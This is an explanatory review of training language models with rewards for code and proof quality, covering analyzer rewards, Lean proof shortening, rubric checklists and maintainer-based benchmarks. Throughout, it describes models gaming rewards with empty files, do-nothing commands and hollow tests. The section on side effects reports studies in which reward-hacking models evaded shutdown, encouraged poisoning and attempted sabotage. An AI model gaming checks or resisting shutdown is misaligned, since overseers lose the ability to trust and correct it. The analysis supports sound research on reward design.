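Training would reward a model for brevity thousands of times, rather than requesting it once in a prompt, and the gate's mistakes make that risky. In the sample of 200 solutions, Petrov and colleagues found 13 errors by the gate, and 10 of them were proofs that it had accepted despite a missing step. Leaving out a step makes a proof shorter, so training a model to write concise proofs under this gate would favor exactly the omissions that the gate overlooks. Training models to shorten formal proofs avoids this problem, because a proof assistant rejects any proof with a gap.

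### What the measures leave out

Mathematicians want a proof to be more than correct and short. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) write that a good proof also helps the reader see why the result holds, and which steps were crucial and which were routine. This helps mathematicians see whether the argument extends to other problems. It also makes the proof more robust. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear, someone can probably fix the error and keep the approach.

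Klowden and Tao also explain why taste has helped mathematicians spot errors. Experienced mathematicians get an impression of a proof, its "smell", well before they have checked the steps. This impression has been partly evidence about the writer, because people with good intuition tend to write mostly correct proofs, while those without it tend to write visibly messy ones. A language model can write a polished proof without that intuition, so the same impression is weaker evidence that the proof is correct. ProofRank's unfiltered ratings are consistent with this explanation.

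A correct proof can also be inelegant. Klowden and Tao mention the proofs that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote for 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A proof assistant verified them, but they contained redundant and inexplicable steps. Klowden and Tao worry that training on formal correctness alone will lead to "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader little.

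Newer models can differ greatly in style even when they make no detectable errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. An automated check found no errors in the proofs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but Fable's averaged 702 words and Astra's 375, compared with 314 in the standard English translation of Euclid. About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions, postulates and other basics, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Li and colleagues interpret this as a habit of building arguments from basics instead of using established theorems. Part of the difference may arise because the models were instructed to list everything they used, while Euclid leaves many basics unstated.

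Rewarding exposition also carries a risk. Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a proof can be too slickly written, making the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. The compressibility ratio could easily penalize these signs. The judge may cut a sentence warning that the next step is subtle, because it isn't part of the logical argument, and the proof would then score worse for including it.

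None of ProofRank's five measures tests whether a reader can do anything new after reading a proof. Insightfulness comes closest, and it isn't in the ratings. A developer could test readers directly, much as MaintainCoder measured maintainability by changing what the code had to do. For the rook problem, one group of students could read the border-cell proof and another the proof with overlapping sets. Both groups would then try to solve the problem for a rectangular board, or find a mistake planted in a similar proof. If the students who read the more elegant proof did better, that would be a reason to reward elegance regardless of anyone's taste.

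## Training experiments that reward quality

A score can match experts' opinions of existing work and still train a model to produce work they wouldn't like. To test for this, researchers have to train a model on the score and compare it with one trained another way. The comparison is most informative if they evaluate both models with a measure that wasn't part of the reward. Most studies so far have relied mainly on the reward itself for evaluation.

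### Why a quality-only reward leads to empty code

When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for clean analyzer reports, it learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. Each extra line of code risks a finding, and nothing in such a reward offsets that risk. Suppose, for example, that each line has a 2% chance of triggering a finding, and that the reward is 1 if there are no findings and 0 otherwise. The average reward for a program with *L* lines is then 0.98<sup>*L*</sup>, which is 0.55 for 30 lines, 0.13 for 100 lines, and 1 for an empty file.

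Test results can make up for it, depending on how the developer combines them with quality. In the table below, the model submits either an empty file or a 30-line attempt. The attempt passes all the tests 90% of the time on an easy problem and 30% of the time on a hard one. Otherwise it fails all of them.

| Submission | Quality only | Equal weights for quality and tests | Quality counts only if all tests pass |
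|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attempt at the easy problem | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Attempt at the hard problem | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

With equal weights, the attempt pays off on the easy problem, but the empty file earns more on the hard one. In general, if quality has weight α, and an attempt gets a clean report with probability *q* and passes with probability *p*, it beats the empty file only when

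$$p > \frac{\alpha(1-q)}{1-\alpha}$$

which is about 0.45 here. Yao and colleagues' penalty of −1 for code that doesn't run raises this threshold, because a real attempt may crash and an empty Python file won't.

The last column shows a correctness gate. The empty file earns nothing, so any attempt with some chance of success is better. As with a reward based only on tests, though, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers fail. A developer can avoid this by rewarding the share of tests passed and adding the quality score only when every test passes. Masud and colleagues describe a similar design, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code runs correctly.

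A gate is only as good as its tests. A program that memorizes the expected outputs can pass them and be very tidy.

### Analyzer rewards for code

Yao and colleagues call their combined method REAL. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, on a weighted average of the analyzer reward and the share of tests passed. For maintainability they used 2,038 programming problems for training and 519 for testing. The results for the smallest and largest models were:

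| Parameters and reward | Passes all tests | Clean MyPy report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 billion, tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 billion, MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 billion, tests and MyPy | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7 billion, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7 billion, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
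| 7 billion, MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7 billion, tests and MyPy | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With MyPy as the only reward, the smallest model stopped solving most of the problems it could solve before. A clean MyPy report also became weaker evidence that the model's code was correct. Before training, 23% of its programs with clean reports were correct, and afterward only 4% were. The largest model lost 2.5 points of correctness under the same reward. It already wrote mostly working code, and adding type annotations to working code is probably a smaller change than deleting it.

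At every model size, the combined reward produced the most programs that were both correct and clean. For the largest model, it did not reduce correctness compared with training on tests alone.

The 92% figure comes from the same checker that supplied the reward, so it shows that the model learned to satisfy MyPy. It is much weaker evidence that the code is easier to maintain, because a model can add the type annotations MyPy checks for without improving anything else. When Yao and colleagues instructed the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to write maintainable code, clean reports rose only to 23%. Much of the later gain may therefore have come from learning MyPy's specific rules.

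Their security results are stronger evidence for rewarding more than passing tests. In one dataset, the task is to write programs that query a database. If a program pastes the user's text straight into the query, an attacker can insert commands, a flaw called SQL injection. Training the largest model on tests alone raised correctness on these tasks from 65% to 87%, but the share of programs with no detected injection flaw fell from 88% to 6%. Presumably the tests contained only harmless input, so programs with the flaw still passed. With the combined reward, 86% of programs were correct and the detector found no flaws in any of them.

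The test set had only 85 tasks, and on a second security dataset the largest model's share of clean programs fell much less when passing tests was the only reward, from 39% to 35%. The same detector was again used both to set the reward and to measure the result. But it checks for a specific, well-understood flaw, so a clean result is more meaningful than a clean result from MyPy. Kirchner and colleagues also found that rewarding only correctness damaged the readability of math solutions, which the reward didn't measure.

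Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, had already tried analyzer rewards on the narrower task of writing unit tests, short programs that each check one function or method. They trained Codex, an early OpenAI coding model with 12 billion parameters, to write tests for about 62,000 methods from 82 C# projects.

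The researchers gave a test a reward of −1 if its syntax was incorrect. Otherwise, the test earned one point for each chosen property it had, such as containing an assertion (a statement of what should be true) or calling the method it was supposed to check. They trained a reward model to predict these rewards, then trained Codex to write tests with higher predicted rewards.

Before training, 83% of Codex's tests had correct syntax, 69% contained an assertion and 63% called the right method. After training, the share with correct syntax rose to 99.6% in the best version, the share with assertions rose by up to 23 percentage points and the share calling the right method rose by up to 18. GPT-4 still included comments more often, in 78% of its tests.

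Training was unstable when it started directly from the original Codex, and the model began to produce repetitive assertions or comments, or empty tests. An empty test has correct syntax, so it scores 0 and avoids the penalty of −1, which makes it a safe output for a model that makes a syntax error in one test out of six. To address this, Steenhoek and colleagues first fine-tuned Codex on tests that already met their criteria. They also chose which version of the model to keep by checking all the quality properties on held-out projects, because a model trained on one property could perform poorly on the others.

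Even without collapse, the reward leaves an easy way to write useless tests. This one has correct syntax, calls the right method and contains an assertion:

```csharp
[TestMethod]
public void TestWithdraw()
{
    var account = new Account(100);
    account.Withdraw(30);
    Assert.IsNotNull(account);
}
```

The test would pass even if `Withdraw` added money to the account. Steenhoek and colleagues measured success with the same analyzer that produced the reward, and left compilation, pass rates and coverage to other work. Their results show that the tests look better, but not that they catch more bugs. A good held-out measure would be to plant bugs in each method and count how many tests then fail.

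### A blinded test with people

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, asked people whether the trained model's code was better. For the reward, they built a library that combines Pylint, MyPy and other analyzers with checks of their own. Each finding has a weight, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical flaw. If the weights add up to *W*, the quality score is 1/(1 + *W*), so a single low-severity finding with weight 1 halves the score. The full reward is

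$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,\frac{1}{1+W}$$

where *r*<sub>correct</sub> is the share of tests passed and *r*<sub>format</sub> rewards putting the code in one properly marked block.

This reward has no correctness gate, and its weights let a tidy program that fails its tests score higher than a correct one. A well-formatted stub with no findings scores 0.7 even if it fails every test, while a fully correct program with two low-severity findings scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3, or 0.67.

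Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Each problem comes with poor starter code for the model to improve. The controls had the same training, except that their reward had no quality term.

| Model | Quality score, control | Quality score, with quality reward | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
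| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 57% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 60% | 61% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 31% | 22% |

None of the models ended up writing stubs. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness didn't suffer, which is true of Qwen and Llama but not of OLMo. OLMo also had the least reward to lose from failing tests, because passing 31% of them earned only 0.09. As in REAL, the weakest model was the most likely to write tidier but less correct code.

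In the human test, annotators compared pairs of solutions to held-out problems, one from the quality-trained Qwen model and one from its control, without knowing which was which. They rated the quality-trained model's code as higher quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval: 71.6% to 84.3%). Few other results show that a quality reward improves anything besides the score it trains on.

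But the test was small and covered only one 3-billion-parameter model, one programming language and problems from the same synthetic set as the training data. Robeyns and Aitchison describe the annotators as experts without giving their number or qualifications. The confidence interval treats all 159 comparisons as independent, so it is too narrow if a few people made most of them.

Annotators may also have been responding partly to correctness. In one of the published pairs, the task involves counting inversions, which are pairs of numbers in the wrong order. The control's program sorts the list first, so it always counts zero. The quality-trained program counts them properly, although it also computes a cryptographic hash of the data and never uses the result. An annotator who preferred the second program may have done so because of the bug in the first. A researcher could separate correctness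 from quality by showing annotators only pairs in which both programs pass the tests.

### What a formal checker leaves open to gaming

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Models trained only to satisfy Lean tend to write enormous proofs. One such proof, for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, runs to 4,357 lines. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs like these. If the original proof *x* has |*x*| tokens and the new proof *y* has |*y*|, the reward is

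$$R = \begin{cases}\dfrac{|x|-|y|}{|x|} & \text{if Lean accepts } y \text{ and } |y| \le |x| \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The published formula would penalize shorter proofs, so its sign is presumably a misprint. With the sign reversed, cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 80 earns 0.6, and deleting it earns 0 because Lean rejects an empty proof. The token count ignores comments and line breaks and counts long names the same as short ones, so the model can't raise its score by removing comments or shortening names.

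Gu and colleagues compared two training methods, expert iteration and reinforcement learning with the reward above. In expert iteration, the model proposes four shorter versions of each proof, Lean checks which are valid, and the model is trained on the shortest valid one if it is at least 20% shorter than the original. They tested both methods on machine-written proofs for two problem sets, miniF2F and the harder PutnamBench. The table gives the average reduction in length for one attempt per proof and for the best of 32 attempts.

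| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 57% | 6% | 18% |
| 7B model before this training | 18% | 56% | 4% | 21% |
| After expert iteration | 49% | 72% | 8% | 26% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64% | 71% | 15% | 21% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best single attempts, but it also made attempts more alike, so extra ones helped less. On PutnamBench, the best of 32 attempts after reinforcement learning was no better than the best of 32 from the model before either kind of training. A developer who plans to draw many samples and keep the best might therefore prefer expert iteration. Gu and colleagues used the model trained with expert iteration to shorten each proof over eight rounds, starting each round from the shortest version so far. The average miniF2F proof went from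 334 tokens to 75.

The model can't shorten a proof by skipping a hard step, because Lean would reject the result. The theorem's statement is also fixed, so the model can't prove something weaker instead. It can game the reward only through its choice among valid proofs.

That choice still matters. Suppose the task is to prove that no whole number from 0 to 999 has a square that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A short formal proof can have Lean check all 1,000 cases. A longer one uses the fact that even squares leave a remainder of 0 and odd squares leave 1. Lean accepts both, but only the longer proof explains the result, and it still works if someone removes the upper limit. The shorter proof is less robust, much like the tangled warning in FrontierCode.

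Gu and colleagues found examples of this. Most of the shortened proofs ran faster in Lean, but some ran much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with brute force. They then repeated the shortening with the same model but selected proofs by estimated running time in Lean instead of length. The slow proofs disappeared. On miniF2F, 81 of 194 proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast as the originals, compared with 56 when length was the target, and they were only slightly longer. This fixed one fault in the score, but running time, like length, isn't what makes a proof easy to understand.

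The length-based model wasn't trained on running time, so the general improvement in speed is evidence that shortening the proofs removed some real waste. Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on shortened proofs and another on the originals, and the first did about 2% better on miniF2F. They didn't test whether people found the shorter proofs easier to understand, although that was one of their main reasons for shortening them.

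Most software has no equivalent of Lean. Tests check some inputs, so a coding model can game both the quality score and the gate.

### A checklist for music programs

*Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric as the quality reward for turning MIDI files into programs in Strudel, a programming language for music. The program should play the same music as the file and be easy to edit. A MIDI file lists every note separately, while a few lines of Strudel can describe a repeating drum pattern or a chord progression. A simple converter can copy the notes almost perfectly, but it produces a long list that is hard to edit.

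Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 10,000 programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first measures how many notes match the original in pitch, instrument and timing, to within 50 milliseconds. The second is the share of 12 yes-or-no checklist items that an LLM judge marks as met. The items include:

- comments on at least 10% as many lines as there are lines of code
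- blank lines making up at least 10% of the program
- a variable that the program defines and reuses
- at least one command that changes timing, such as `.fast`
- at least one command that shifts pitch, such as `.transpose`

A program that doesn't run gets a penalty on both rewards, but one that runs and plays the wrong tune can still earn every readability point, so the two goals compete. When Kim and colleagues gave readability more weight, the programs scored higher on the readability checklist but matched the music less closely. With no readability reward, the model increasingly wrote programs that listed the notes one by one.

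The checklist is easy to satisfy without making a program more readable. These two lines play the same notes:

```js
note("c4 e4 g4")
note("c4 e4 g4").fast(1).transpose(0)
```

The second line speeds the music up by a factor of 1 and shifts the pitch by 0, so the additions do nothing. But the judge is told to apply each checklist item literally, so the second line would satisfy two more items and raise the readability score by 0.17. Kim and colleagues don't report whether their model used tricks like this. They acknowledge that a fixed checklist suits some kinds of music better than others. Three of the 12 items concern scales, chords and pitch, so a sensible program for a drum solo can score at most 0.75.

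They also had an LLM judge rank the programs by readability without using the checklist. This second measure wasn't part of the reward, and its results are less favorable. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter Decomposer with GPT-5.5, using each model's most accurate program out of five.

| Music | Checklist score, Decomposer | Checklist score, GPT-5.5 | How often the ranking put Decomposer first |
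|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pieces | 0.69 | 0.37 | 61% |
| Real songs, under 30 seconds | 0.56 | 0.29 | 44% |
| Real songs, 30 to 60 seconds | 0.68 | 0.31 | 81% |
| GigaMIDI, a mixed collection | 0.56 | 0.25 | 61% |
| Nintendo game music | 0.61 | 0.28 | 49% |
| Folk tunes | 0.45 | 0.28 | 50% |

Decomposer scored far higher on the checklist for all six kinds of music, but clearly ranked better on only three. When Kim and colleagues ranked single attempts from eight systems together, GPT-5.5 beat Decomposer on the synthetic pieces, with an average position of 2.8 against 3.8. Much of the checklist advantage therefore seems to come from learning the checklist. Reinforcement learning did improve the 8-billion-parameter model's average position on synthetic pieces from 5.0 to 3.8, but on short real songs its position went from 4.0 to 4.1 while its checklist score rose.

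The ranking also came from a language model's judgment, and no person rated the programs. Decomposer did much better than GPT-5.5 on accuracy, which doesn't depend on taste, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.27 for matching the notes of short real songs.

Reinforcement learning also made the programs more similar, as it did with proofs. This fits the earlier calculation, in which training turns a mild average preference into a nearly uniform style.

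### Side effects outside the task

A model that learns a taste may apply it where the user doesn't want it. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026) reports this for image generators. Models trained toward popular taste often produced conventionally beautiful pictures when the prompt asked for ugly or low-quality ones. Reward models also penalized unattractive images that matched the prompt perfectly. A coding model could likewise add documentation and type annotations to a five-line script that the user plans to run once and delete.

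A more worrying possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers have produced it by training models on insecure code and on harmful medical advice. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) produced it with harmless answers that expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, which responded to open-ended questions about music, architecture and similar subjects. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on questions from the original study of emergent misalignment.

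Woodruff also trained a control model on popular preferences, stated just as strongly in reply to the same kinds of questions. It gave notably fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on unpopular preferences. The effect persisted when the model expressed its unpopular tastes mildly and explained them at length, and it also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Readers of the post raised two main objections. One reader asked whether the model had become "evil" or had only learned to say unpopular things, since harmful opinions are usually unpopular. A good test would use questions where the ethical answer is the unpopular one. Another reader suspected that almost any strange data would have the same effect, tried it, and reported that it did. The control with popular tastes shows that the effect depends on which tastes the model learns, but it can't rule out strangeness as the cause,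 because popular tastes aren't strange.

The control is probably the closer comparison for training on experts' opinions of code, since experts' preferences about naming and structure are mostly conventional. Woodruff also trained the model to state preferences, while a quality reward trains it to produce work that others prefer. His result is a reason to check for side effects, but it doesn't show that rewarding elegance causes them.

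Reward hacking poses a more direct risk. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of harmless tasks. The examples were single, low-stakes exchanges, according to a post about the work, *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*. The trained models also gamed new kinds of tasks. In some cases they became more broadly misaligned, for example by encouraging users to poison their husbands and trying to evade shutdown. Padding a program with `.fast(1)` to satisfy a checklist is the same sort of low-stakes hack.

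Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say it needs confirmation with more realistic tasks and training methods. Their models copied written examples of hacking, while a model in reinforcement learning discovers hacks by itself. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* has the same limitation. It describes 8,993 tasks whose prompts explain the scoring. Fine-tuning a model to hack the tasks with minor harms led to much more hacking on the others.

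In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi summarizes a study in which a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to hack its rewards. It then cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but the misalignment remained in agentic tasks, so a developer who tests the model only in chat could miss the problem.

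*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) offers one explanation for this spread. Models can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but the general solution, misbehaving everywhere, is more stable and efficient. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect, so a developer shouldn't rely on intuition about which rewards are safe.

According to thezvi's summary, three measures worked: preventing the hacks, making safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that it learns the hack without the wider misbehavior. For a quality reward, preventing hacks would include closing loopholes such as empty code and do-nothing commands before training starts. Neither Robeyns and Aitchison nor Kim and colleagues report testing their trained models for wider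 misbehavior. Such a test takes little work, because a developer can run the same questions and agentic tasks before and after training, with a model trained only for correctness as the control.

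## Reviews by maintainers and records from real projects

Reviews by maintainers and records from working projects cover code that people have to maintain, unlike the short programs in these training experiments. They show how often code that passes its tests falls short of maintainers' standards, and what happens to AI-written code as a project grows. None of this evidence compares a model trained on expert judgments with one trained without them.

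### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainer

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest for its study of SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change, but they knew the changes had passed automated tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests but otherwise review as they normally would.

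METR counted every change that failed the automated tests as a rejection. To check whether this was fair, it had the maintainers review 31 failing changes for 27 issues. They found an acceptable change for only one of those issues.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long ago. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 before comparing it with the test results. On average, approval was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. The two gaps imply that about 57.6% of the models' changes passed the tests and that maintainers approved about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment.

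The baseline has only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for such human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but even a 16-point gap is large.

In the baseline, maintainers turned down almost a third of the human work that their own projects had accepted. Standards may have changed since, or the reviewers may have been stricter than whoever merged the changes. Either way, the result adds to the doubts about reward models such as Themis that learn from merged changes. The human authors had usually been able to revise their work after feedback, while the models had one attempt, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standards.

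Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Many rejections were for reasons other than style, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't properly fix the issue. Maintainers approved only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's changes, although many of its failures were now only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

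The 24-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much a reward for good taste could add, because part of it consists of ordinary bugs, which better tests would also catch. METR recorded only one reason for each rejection, so its categories can't show whether changes with poor style were also more likely to contain bugs.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their gaps may reflect a strict reviewer rather than a strict project. The exact figures are also dated, because the best systems now pass nearly all of this benchmark's tests.

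### Writing a rubric that is hard to cheat

METR's maintainers judged each change after seeing it. The maintainers who built FrontierCode wrote their standards down in advance, so that software could apply them to any number of solutions. Lu and colleagues worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects on the original 150 tasks. The rubrics combine several kinds of check:

| What the rubric covers | How the benchmark checks it |
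|---|---|
| Behavior | Runs tests, which a language model may first adapt to the solution's function names or wording |
| The model's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines the solution may change |
| Build and formatting | Runs the project's own commands |
| Readability, design and conventions | An LLM judge applies a criterion that the maintainer wrote |

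If the task were to fix a bug in `Withdraw`, the check on the model's own tests would catch the useless unit test from the previous section, which only asserts that the account exists and so would pass on the buggy code too. However, a test that always fails would satisfy the check, so the benchmark also has to confirm that the tests pass on the new code.

Criteria that aren't blockers mostly concern style, type safety and readability. Missing them lowers a solution's score but doesn't reduce it to zero. The logging criterion, which is a blocker, is based on the maintainer's expectation that someone may change `LOG_WARNING()` later, rather than on a trial that changed the function and counted the lost messages.

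Before release, each task's author had to act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a passing score from the rubric with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to see whether the rubric unfairly rejected it. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, also had its coding agent, Devin, look for new ways to cheat. Finally, the author wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%. Other reviewers went over the result.

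Anyone using rubrics as a training reward could copy this procedure. An author trying to cheat the music-program checklist would probably have thought of adding `.fast(1)` within minutes. But one person and one agent making a few attempts search much less thoroughly than reinforcement learning, which tries thousands of solutions and reinforces whatever scores well. The readability and design criteria also depend on an LLM judge, which may have the biases found in other judges of code.

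The newest version is harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has tasks from 55% more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers. These are some of the scores, with each model at its best setting:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
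| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Some of the drop comes from the scoring. A model that meets each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them 48% of the time on tasks with seven blockers, but only 35% on tasks with ten. A lower score on the new version therefore doesn't mean that the typical solution has many more faults. The larger spread between models could come from the blockers, the bigger changes or the new projects, since all three changed at once.

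Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which is closer to correctness than to taste. One example is fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user mentioned only one place. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers often found edge cases that the merged version missed, and in one project an automated audit found a security flaw.

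Cognition sells Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. It keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether a criterion reflects widely shared standards or one maintainer's habits. Models have also been able to cheat by using the internet. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use, such as consulting a source that contains the solution.

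### Making an agent live with its own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses actual later changes instead of forecasts about them. It has 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design, and if it builds its first version around Python, it has to adapt that code to the other languages later.

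Besides running hidden tests, the researchers measured structural erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity collects in a few overgrown functions. They gave each function *f* a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)}$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of lines of source code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

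For example, a program might have one large function (complexity 16, 64 lines) and eight small ones (complexity 4, 16 lines each). The large function has a mass of 128 and the small ones have 16 each, so erosion is 128/256, or 0.50. A new feature needs eight more branches and 36 more lines. If the agent puts them all in the large function, its mass rises to 240 and erosion to 0.65. If it writes two new functions with four branches and 18 lines each, erosion falls to 0.43.

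Agents mostly did the former. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a helper.

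Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each. Erosion rose in 53% of these projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, twice the 0.34 in the human projects. Comparing trends is less fair than comparing levels, because a benchmark stage adds a whole feature to a young program, which has more room to get worse, while a commit may change a few lines of a mature one.

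The researchers also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as verbosity and over-engineering. The table compares this prompt with a plain one. A stage counts as fully correct only if the program passes every test for that stage and all earlier ones.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Stages fully correct, plain prompt | Stages fully correct, quality prompt |
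|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the quality prompt, the agents' code started cleaner but generally deteriorated about as fast as it did without the prompt. GPT-5.4 was an exception, and its code improved between the first stage and the last. A single instruction is much weaker than training, so a model trained on maintainers' judgments might keep its code clean for longer, but nobody has tested that on this benchmark.

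The last two columns show that the tidier programs were no more robust as requirements changed. GPT-5.5's erosion fell by more than half, yet it got 18 stages fully right instead of 29. That difference may be partly luck, because one early mistake can spoil every later stage, and the plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run. The instruction to avoid over-engineering may also have led agents to leave out error handling that the tests required. Still, if low erosion made code much easier to extend correctly, these results should show some sign of it.

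### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks can't show what happens when people and AI work on a project together for months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each project's adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file.

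Growing projects may be more likely to adopt new tools, so the researchers matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that didn't adopt Cursor and compared the changes in the two groups. For instance, if complexity rose by 50% in the adopting projects and by 6% in the others, the estimated effect would be 1.50/1.06 − 1, or about 42%. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have developed alike without Cursor. Their similar trends before adoption support that assumption but don't prove it.

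| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Static analyzer warnings | +30.3% |
| Cognitive complexity of the whole codebase | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

The gain in speed disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. These increases were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

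Much of the increase reflects the amount of new code. In a second model of how speed, size and quality affect one another from month to month, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. He and colleagues conclude that projects growing equally fast without Cursor might have collected about as many warnings. The remaining 9% increase in complexity is better evidence that the AI-assisted code was itself more complicated.

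The second model also links complexity to later work, which few studies of metrics have done over time. Its fitted coefficient implies that a 41.6% rise in complexity reduces the number of lines added the following month by about 22%. That fits the idea that complex code slows developers down. But lines added are a poor measure of progress, since a well-designed project may need fewer of them. Some developers had also probably stopped using Cursor, which could itself reduce the number of lines added.

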